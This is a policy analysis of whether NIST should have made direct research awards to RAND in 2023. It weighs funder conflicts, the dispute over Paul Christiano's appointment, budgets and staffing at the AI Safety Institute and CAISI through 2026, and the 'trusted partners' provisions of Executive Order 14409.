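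If the National Academies had drafted the clause that assigned them a Defense Department study, they would have been giving themselves a commission. Nobody has shown that RAND did anything like this.

The strength of the concern also depends on what RAND drafted. If its staff worked only on the reporting requirements, the connection to a NIST research grant is fairly remote. If they also drafted NIST's instructions to develop tests for biological risks, and NIST then planned to pay RAND to develop those tests, the concern is much stronger. If RAND had proposed the subject and terms of the NIST award itself, that would be close to the standard example of biased ground rules. RAND's drafts for the White House and its correspondence with NIST that autumn would show which of these happened. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail by 27 September 2024.

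The rules also have a gap, because the standard case concerns an organisation that sets the terms while working under an earlier government contract. It isn't known who paid for RAND's staff to work on the order. If RAND used philanthropic money, its work might fall outside the standard case, even though the risk of self-serving advice would be just as great.

The public evidence does not clearly show biased ground rules in the legal sense, but the case was close enough that NIST should have asked RAND what it had drafted, and kept RAND's staff from defining any research that RAND might be paid to do. An open competition would also have helped. Matheny himself had recommended prize challenges to the House Science Committee in June, partly because they open a field to small businesses and other newcomers.

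RAND's objectivity would have depended on the assignment. RAND would have been judging a policy it had recommended if it had studied whether the order's reporting threshold was sensible. Matheny's trusteeship would have been an issue if RAND had tested Anthropic's models, at least until he resigned. A laboratory trial with a fixed method and independent judges would have raised fewer problems.

RAND's staff may have known before other researchers what the White House planned to ask of NIST. This was a real concern, but an ordinary application period would have removed most of the advantage, because everyone could read the order once it was public. A direct award three days after the order's release would not have given other researchers time to catch up. If RAND also had private information about NIST's own plans, NIST could have shared it with every applicant.

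### Whether the money should have counted against RAND

Politico's anonymous technology-company source wondered how RAND could keep making inroads in government while taking Open Philanthropy's money. As an argument for choosing someone else, this depends on several premises:

1. Open Philanthropy gave RAND a large amount of money and wanted more attention to catastrophic risks from AI.
2. The money made RAND more likely to produce work that supported this view.
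3. That tendency would have affected the research NIST had in mind.
4. NIST could not have corrected for it.
5. NIST had other candidates with fewer or weaker ties.

The size of the gifts and Open Philanthropy's priorities are undisputed. Open Philanthropy recorded the October gift under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

The effect of the money on RAND is much less certain. According to Schreckinger, RAND says Open Philanthropy's funding does not influence the substance of RAND's recommendations. Bordelon replied that, as he understood it, Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the area it wanted a group to study, but he thought this was enough to steer think tanks towards existential risk and discourage critics from speaking publicly. Both views could be right, because a donor can leave every conclusion to the researchers and still influence policy by paying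 for many more studies of one danger than of another. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its research topics.

One defence of RAND is that a philanthropic grant does not let the recipient profit from a particular result. Unlike a company testing its own product, RAND would not have lost sales by reporting an unfavourable result, in this case that chatbots gave attackers no help. In January 2024 it published a study that found no significant effect. Open Philanthropy made further gifts afterwards, which is some evidence that it did not punish unwelcome findings. The evidence isn't strong, because the study did not rule out that later models would be more dangerous, and a recipient can worry about renewal even if its donor has never threatened to withdraw funding.

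RAND's defenders can also point out that most of its money is public. Losing Open Philanthropy's support would not have threatened RAND as a whole, although it could have ended individual programmes or jobs. But public money also creates dependence, since RAND may hesitate to criticise the agencies that pay for most of its work.

The Washington Examiner raises another possibility, that donors often support people who already agree with them. Matheny's career fits this explanation. Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed with his past work on technology and security, which began long before the 2023 gifts. If so, the money gave him more staff and studies to promote views he already held. Researchers with equally good arguments but no rich supporter would have had less chance to be heard.

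Funder ties matter most when officials compare advice from several organisations. Fortune (2023) summarised a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. An official who hears the same warning from a congressional aide, a think tank and an agency colleague may take it as independent confirmation, even if all three have the same funder. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it appeared, though the warning could still be correct.

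Whether any bias would have affected NIST's research depends on the subject of the award, which was not disclosed. RAND's outlook would have mattered a great deal if NIST had asked which AI risks deserved attention, but less if NIST had specified the question, the method and the standard of success. NIST could also have reduced the risk by requiring disclosure of funders and setting the same conditions on method that would have answered the complaint about research quality. A NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency "maintains scientific independence in all of its work", but did not describe any safeguards for these awards.

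The argument supports requiring disclosure and placing conditions on an award, but not excluding RAND altogether. To justify exclusion, NIST would have needed evidence that donors had influenced RAND's findings, or that it could get similar work from an organization with fewer funder ties.

### Comparing RAND with other possible recipients

Suppose NIST wanted to pay for tests of whether AI models help people with dangerous biology. It might have considered RAND, an AI company, a university laboratory with industry funding or a nonprofit that specialises in AI safety. The same questions apply to all of them:

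| Recipient | Financial stake in the result | Biased ground rules | Impaired objectivity or dependence | Unequal access to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | No direct stake | A concern if its staff drafted NIST's tasks | Might assess policies it had recommended, and relied on one donor for most of its recorded private grants | May have seen drafts of the order |
| AI company | Large, since results could affect sales and regulation | A concern if it proposes tests that favour its own models | Would judge its own products or those of rivals | Could learn rivals' secrets by testing their models |
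| University laboratory with industry money | Usually none for the laboratory, but staff may own shares or work as consultants | A concern if its staff advised NIST on the award | May need future money or computing power from a company it tests | May know about a sponsor's unreleased models |
| AI safety nonprofit | Usually none | A concern if it helped to design the official tests | May rely heavily on one donor and have publicly predicted the danger it is testing for | May have tested unreleased models for companies |

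The AI company has the most serious conflict. NIST would need its help because outsiders can't properly test an unreleased model without access to it. But the company could supply the model under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) while someone else judged the results.

University affiliation does not guarantee independence. The Washington Examiner reported that Georgetown's CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding at the time. A laboratory that relies on a technology company for money or computing power could be under more pressure than RAND, especially if NIST asked it to test that company's models. A laboratory would have the greatest advantage over RAND if it had several unrelated sponsors and none of them made the models being tested.

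The safety nonprofit might share Open Philanthropy's outlook and depend more on its money than RAND did, since RAND had a much broader base of income. But RAND had reportedly helped write the order, which most small nonprofits had not, so NIST would have had to look more closely at RAND's part in setting the rules.

All four have ties, but those ties should not all count equally. NIST would have had good reason to keep an AI company from judging its own models. RAND, the university and the nonprofit could all have been acceptable for a well-defined study if they had disclosed their ties and NIST had chosen the assignment carefully. It would have been unfair to reject RAND because of its ties to Open Philanthropy and then choose a university team without asking who paid for its work.

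### The dispute over Paul Christiano

A similar argument broke out over a job at NIST in March 2024, three months after the December letter. VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post at the AI Safety Institute. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend.

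According to VentureBeat's sources, the employees feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism (the view that humanity's long-term future should be a high priority) would compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. One source also alleged that officials had rushed his hiring without telling staff, and that the appointment came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

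The allegation of a rushed process resembles the committee's complaint about the planned awards, because in both cases people objected that officials had made a choice privately. It was separate from the objection to Christiano's beliefs. Skipping a proper hiring process would have been wrong whoever officials appointed, and following one would not have satisfied employees who thought an effective altruist could not be objective.

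Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that the executive order gave NIST. He also wrote that people should welcome a quick appointment, given the order's deadlines. But he had some sympathy for the scientists, noting that NIST was used to well-grounded measurement and was now trying to evaluate hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment would drive out NIST's best people.

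Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April 2024. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Laurie Locascio welcomed him and four other new leaders, who she said would help establish the measurement science for safe AI. One of the others was Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who had written a book criticising the power of large philanthropists, so the leadership team did not consist only of people with Christiano's outlook.

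The evidence for the protest is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous people with what it called direct knowledge, and did not say how many employees had threatened to leave. It asked Raimondo, Christiano and Elizabeth Kelly for comment but had received no replies by publication. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, later cited the dispute as a sign that politics was damaging NIST's reputation for neutrality. He took his account of the threats from VentureBeat, so it does not corroborate them. He also wrote that the threats followed the appointment, but VentureBeat had reported them before Raimondo announced it.

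Christiano was one of Anthropic's trustees, alongside Matheny until December 2023, and stepped down in April 2024 to take the NIST job. Under federal ethics rules, employees generally must stay out of specific matters involving an organisation they served as a trustee within the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. That rule could have applied when the institute signed a testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024.

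No equivalent rule requires scientists to step aside because of their beliefs about the future. A fair one would be hard to write, because people who think catastrophic risk is exaggerated may also let their beliefs affect their work, by neglecting tests for dangers they consider implausible. Bordelon described a third group of researchers who expect AI to develop unevenly, like other technologies, and who attract little money or attention. NIST could have guarded against all of these biases by having people who disagreed about AI's dangers review the choice of tests before anyone ran them.

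## Relying on outside experts when an agency lacks money and staff

Reviewing AI tests requires people who understand them, and in late 2023 NIST had little money to hire such people. VentureBeat reported that the agency had about 3,400 staff and an annual budget of just over $1.6 billion, which had to cover all its work, from atomic clocks to fire research. The executive order added many duties but no funds. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence called the institute "an unfunded mandate".

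### NIST's duties and its budget

Most of NIST's work under the order was due by 26 July 2024, including its red-teaming guidelines and the first steps towards benchmarks for dangerous capabilities.

Some of this work suited NIST's existing skills. The agency has tested facial recognition software since 2017, as Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) notes, and it ranks products by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. But those tests have right answers, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Designing a biosecurity benchmark takes people who understand both language models and biology, because they have to decide which laboratory steps matter, how to ask about them safely and how much help counts as dangerous.

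The institute had no appropriation of its own when NIST staff described the planned awards on 2 November 2023. It started in fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023, before Congress had passed that year's budget. Agencies were operating under continuing resolutions, temporary laws that mostly hold spending at the previous year's rate and generally rule out new activities. President Biden signed the budget covering NIST on 9 March 2024. The institute received $10 million, and it got the same amount in each of the next two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

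Funding for the rest of the agency was falling. NIST's research account reportedly shrank by $33 million in fiscal 2024, including $12.3 million from grants and similar awards. If those figures are right, NIST cut more from outside research than Congress gave the AI Safety Institute for all its work. The $33 million is far less than the 10 per cent cut to NIST's programmes that Lofgren described, so the two figures must cover different things.

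NIST had other urgent expenses. It told the House Science Committee that it had more than $1.1 billion of overdue maintenance and had stopped some radiation calibration services because its facilities had deteriorated. It was also providing up to $8.5 million a year for its database of software flaws, nearly as much as the AI Safety Institute's whole budget.

NIST probably turned to outside experts in November 2023 because it had nine months, no new money and too few people with the right mix of skills. The 2024 cuts came too late to explain that plan, but they help to explain why the shortage lasted. For fiscal 2025 the administration requested $50 million for NIST's AI work, most of it for the institute. NIST described this as an increase of $41.7 million, which implies that it was then spending about $8.3 million on the same work. Congress left the institute's funding at $10 million.

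Congress was therefore asking NIST for careful research, awarded through competition, while cutting the money for it. Running a competition takes work because staff must write the notice, find reviewers, answer applicants' questions and document the choice. An agency short of staff will be tempted to skip these steps and turn to someone it already knows.

The six signatories would probably reply that other members, the appropriators, wrote the budget. Three of the six asked the appropriators in February 2024 for an extra $10 million for the institute. They could add that a competition costs little compared with the award, and that an agency with little money has more reason to look for the best use of it. This is a good defence of the six but a weaker one of Congress, since every member votes on the final budget.

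### How long a competition would have taken

Suppose NIST had published a funding notice on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Commerce Department announced the institute. That would have been fast, since staff first had to agree on a subject, an amount and the criteria. The table compares three competitions with a direct award started on the same day, using assumed times for review and award. A direct award would still have needed review and legal checks.

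| Route | Applications | Review and selection | Legal checks and award | Date of award | Days left before 26 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct award | None | 30 days | 30 days | 14 January | 194 |
| Hurried competition | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 13 February | 164 |
| Ordinary competition | 60 days | 60 days | 45 days | 28 April | 89 |
| Slow competition | 60 days | 90 days | 60 days | 12 June | 44 |

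The ordinary competition is the most realistic of the three, and it leaves less than 13 weeks for the research. RAND's teams had seven weeks to plan their fictional attacks, and the judging, analysis and writing took additional time. A group with a study already designed might have had first results by July, but NIST would have had almost no time to use them in its guidance. A group starting from nothing would have missed the deadline, and a slow competition would have made every group miss it.

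A hurried competition would have taken only 30 days longer than a direct award and left more than five months for the work. If NIST had to wait for the institute's own appropriation, it could not have made an award of any kind before 9 March 2024, more than three weeks after the hurried competition would have ended. A direct award would have saved time only if NIST had paid for it from its existing programmes.

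Research finished after the July deadline could also still have been useful, because NIST kept revising its guidance. In January 2025 it published a second draft of its guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, which a study completed in autumn 2024 could have improved. The signatories thought good tests might take years, so they had even less reason to accept that a month mattered.

The deadlines therefore justify a short application period, a brief notice and a small first award. They also justify early conversations with groups that NIST already knew, because an agency needs some idea of what researchers can do before it can write a sensible notice. They don't justify having no public call at all. The committee leaders' letter came 42 days after the briefing of 2 November. NIST may not have been ready to publish on the day of the briefing, but a 30-day application period would have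 fitted within that time.

### Labour, expertise and judgement

The risk of hiring outside experts depends on what the agency buys from them. Suppose NIST wanted to test whether a chatbot can help a beginner grow cells in a laboratory.

- If NIST buys labour, it writes the questions and scoring rules itself, then pays a firm to put 5,000 questions to ten models and record the answers. Many firms could do this, and NIST could check the work by repeating a sample.
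- If NIST buys expertise, it pays biologists to explain where beginners usually fail and to write questions about those steps. NIST doesn't have this knowledge, but it still chooses what to measure and can ask other biologists for a second opinion.
- If NIST hands over judgement, it lets the outside group decide which dangers deserve a test or what score makes a model too risky, and then publishes the answer as its own.

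Federal rules bar agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental" functions, which include setting agency policy. But a contractor can still end up making an agency's decisions if the agency's staff can't evaluate its advice. If a contractor recommends treating a score of 60 per cent as dangerous and nobody at NIST can say why the threshold shouldn't be 40 or 80, the contractor has in effect set the threshold.

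It is not known which of these NIST meant to buy in 2023. A think tank like RAND mainly sells expertise, but its studies usually include conclusions about what matters and what the government should do. NIST would have needed staff who could use the evidence without automatically adopting the conclusions.

Those staff would have needed to know enough to define the question, recognise a sound method, find reviewers who were not close colleagues of the applicant, and read the results critically, but not enough to do the whole study themselves. An official with no training in statistics could take RAND's 2024 finding of no significant difference as proof that chatbots were harmless, whereas someone who had run a trial would ask how small an effect the study could have detected.

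An agency can check a contractor's work by repeating a small part of it. If a contractor had tested models on 5,000 questions, for example, NIST could put 100 of them to the same models. Similar scores would give it some reason to trust the rest. NIST would need a few engineers, some computing power and an award that entitles it to the contractor's code and data.

In December 2023, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) advised that the institute should set the research agenda and do key parts of the critical research itself. The committee valued the voluntary work of the consortium's members, but did not think they should lead sensitive or essential projects on their own. Its reasons were that much of the government's AI strategy would depend on what the institute produced, and that the institute was part of a neutral federal agency.

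The committee called for "hard funding", meaning a dependable budget, so that the institute could employ full-time researchers and buy enough computing power. It thought the institute could then both make substantial grants and do original research, and it did not object to paying outsiders. NIST staff, however, described the planned awards before the institute had a director or a budget.

NAIAC suggested several models, including the National Institutes of Health, which by its figures spends 83 per cent of its budget on outside grants, 11 per cent on its own researchers and about 6 per cent on administration. With the same split, an institute with $10 million would have $8.3 million for grants but only $1.1 million for its own researchers, enough for perhaps five or six people and hardly any computing. The National Institutes of Health can send most of its money out and still employ thousands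 of scientists because its budget is more than $40 billion. A small agency has to spend a larger share in-house to be competent at all. The other American models that NAIAC named had budgets of roughly $100 million or more, and it pointed out that Britain had announced an initial £100 million for its own institute.

### Whether outsourcing keeps an agency weak

People learn to test AI systems by running tests that go wrong and working out why. If they work for a contractor, most of what they learn stays with the contractor when the award ends. The contractor is then the best-qualified candidate for the next award, while the agency's staff are no better at judging its proposal than before. The award has also used money that could have paid agency staff. After several such awards, the agency may be able to do little more than sign awards and pass on reports.

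Two think tanks have argued for more expertise inside the agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI because, it argues, occasional consultations with industry and companies' reports about themselves cannot replace sustained, independent assessment. Brookings wanted Congress to make the institute permanent and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan technical experts. Both arguments mainly concern dependence on AI companies. They apply less to a nonprofit or a university, which has no product to protect, although the agency's staff would still miss the chance to learn from doing the work.

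One reason to use outside experts is that the government hires slowly. Federal rules make it hard to recruit technical staff quickly and to keep them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July 2026 that the experts who test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to attract them for "tours of duty", periods of government service between other jobs. An agency that waits until it has its own experts may produce nothing useful for a year or two, and by then the models will have changed. If it pays a group already doing the work, and some of the agency's staff join in, those staff can learn from people who have made the early mistakes.

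The institute's record partly supports both sides. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models. Working with its British counterpart, it published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. It had existed for about a year, had $10 million and had made no known award to RAND. A small government team could evidently learn to test leading models fairly quickly. But it had help from Britain, access from the companies and experienced recruits from outside government, and it published both evaluations months after the order's July deadline. Its record therefore does not show that NIST could have met the deadline alone.

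Outside research is most likely to strengthen an agency that already has a few people able to direct it. In November 2023 NIST had experienced staff such as Elham Tabassi, but the new institute had no leader and no team. The institute could reasonably have bought labour and some expertise, on terms that let NIST scientists work on the project and gave them its data. It was poorly placed to buy advice about which risks mattered, because it could not yet have challenged that advice.

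### CAISI's money and staff in 2026

CAISI still has a small budget. (It took its latest name, CAISSI, this autumn. President Trump has ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, reports from NASA.)

| Fiscal year | Requested or proposed for the institute or CAISI | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million, requested by members of both chambers | $10 million |
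| 2025 | $40.1 million, requested by the administration | $10 million |
| 2026 | | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| 2027 | $20 million in a House bill; its sponsor wants $100 million | Not settled by early November 2026 |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the loan as $10 million from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which CAISI is spreading over two years. It puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says CAISI gets about one-eighth of the British budget. The Associated Press left out the loan, so the two comparisons agree fairly well. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder, but Transformer's account of CAISI's regular budget matches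 FedScoop's.

NIST's AI research has $55 million for the current year, including $10 million for CAISI, according to an April 2026 letter to House appropriators from a group of companies, universities and advocacy organisations (ARI, 2026). The group asked Congress to increase these amounts. Carnegie Mellon University, which had won $6 million from NIST in 2024, signed the letter. Outside groups that may apply for an agency's money have an interest in its budget, though that is no reason to dismiss their request.

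NIST still relies on an outside organisation, MITRE, for prominent AI work. It has put $20 million, twice CAISI's yearly appropriation, into the two AI centres that MITRE operates. In August NIST (2026) announced that it would use these centres to carry out two projects for the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up AI innovation.

In May, House appropriators instead proposed a 2027 bill that would cut NIST's funding by $160 million, to around $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The April letter put the agency's 2026 funding at $1.85 billion, so the two totals evidently cover different accounts.

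Two signers of the December 2023 letter are now trying to get CAISI more money. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. He admitted that he didn't yet know the right figure for the funding or the cap. Zoe Lofgren said she would have supported the $100 million.

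The episode makes the committee's reply about the budget more convincing. Transformer explains that a House rule caps the amount such bills can authorise at a level set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million. Its sources say the rule stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which doesn't quite match Roll Call's account. Authorising even $20 million would only permit the spending, and the appropriators would still have to provide the money.

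Staffing is less secure than funding. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned after a few months, and NIST's head now also acts as CAISI's director. According to NIST, at least two of CAISI's teams, those for assessing leading models and for partnerships, were not hiring by the end of September. Paul Christiano, whose appointment NIST employees had reportedly opposed, was still head of AI safety in July. Transformer described CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

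CAISI still looks for outside help, and does so more openly than NIST did in November 2023. NIST's public web page *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to get in touch and mentions federal jobs, guest researcher posts and collaborations with nonprofits. This gives people NIST doesn't know a way to be noticed, although it isn't a competition.

The White House may also take some of CAISI's experienced staff. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* says the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there, citing a report in The Information that relied on a White House official. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Supporters think this could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political staff will soften or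 suppress its findings. The accounts rest on unnamed sources, but if they are right, NIST may lose some of the people it needs to direct and check outside research.

### Trusted partners under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It creates a role for "trusted partners", meaning organisations that get early access to AI models with advanced cyber capabilities so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. The term does not mean outside testers like RAND, though it might suggest them.

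Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. They were to develop secret benchmarks for cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to show such a model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, and they help the government choose those partners. NIST's director is one of several officials the lead agencies must consult.

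The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the order does not define a trusted partner. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) warns that without published criteria, officials may give early access to the best models to companies they already know. Early access is a commercial advantage, and smaller infrastructure firms that need the tools could lose out.

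This is close to the complaint that House Science Committee leaders made in 2023, but the benefit here is access instead of money, so the rules on grant competitions don't apply. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* makes a related criticism of the secret benchmarks. When the government judges medicines or cars, it usually publishes some criteria, takes comments and leaves records that courts and journalists can examine. Secrecy is easier to defend for a benchmark, which could show attackers what a model can do, than for the rules on who may become a partner.

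The memo proposes two changes. The first is for NIST to consult the public and then publish criteria based on what a partner does, with advice from the NSA and CISA. The memo cites an earlier CISA partnership with industry, whose first members were mostly large technology and security companies. The partnership never published clear membership criteria, and CISA's own advisers later told the agency to be more open about how to join. NIST has the experience to write such criteria, and writing them would cost far less than testing models.

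The other proposal would have the Defense Department's FFRDCs, or sponsored research centres, test models against the secret benchmarks. The centres would report whether a model exceeds each threshold, falls short of it or can't be classified, and the NSA's director would still make the decision. The memo suggests centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon, but not RAND, which also runs FFRDCs.

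Under this plan the government would pay for outside labour and expertise but make the judgements itself. The memo argues that FFRDCs have no stake in the result, because their sponsors pay them and restrict their outside work, so AI developers can't control their income. This is a good answer to the worry about industry influence, but it is less convincing about government influence, since all the suggested centres depend on agencies involved in the order. For example, a centre sponsored by the Defense Department might hesitate to report that the NSA's benchmark was badly designed, because the NSA is part of that department.

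It would also be expensive, with the memo roughly estimating $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million for each year after that. The first year alone would cost three to seven and a half times CAISI's annual appropriation. Paying for FFRDCs would put experienced people to work sooner, but the same money could build a much larger permanent team at CAISI. The order provides no new money for either option. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear who should do the technical work on benchmarks and with what resources.

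On 26 June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, after reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and continue its work alongside other agencies. He did not ask for more money or mention trusted partners or awards to outside groups. He was the only signatory, so the letter is weaker evidence of opinion in Congress than the House committee's unanimous vote the day before.

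Budd's request is still relevant to whether a small agency can do this work well. He argued that published findings help researchers outside government and the wider field. They also let those researchers find the agency's mistakes, an inexpensive form of review for an office that can't afford many reviewers of its own. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.
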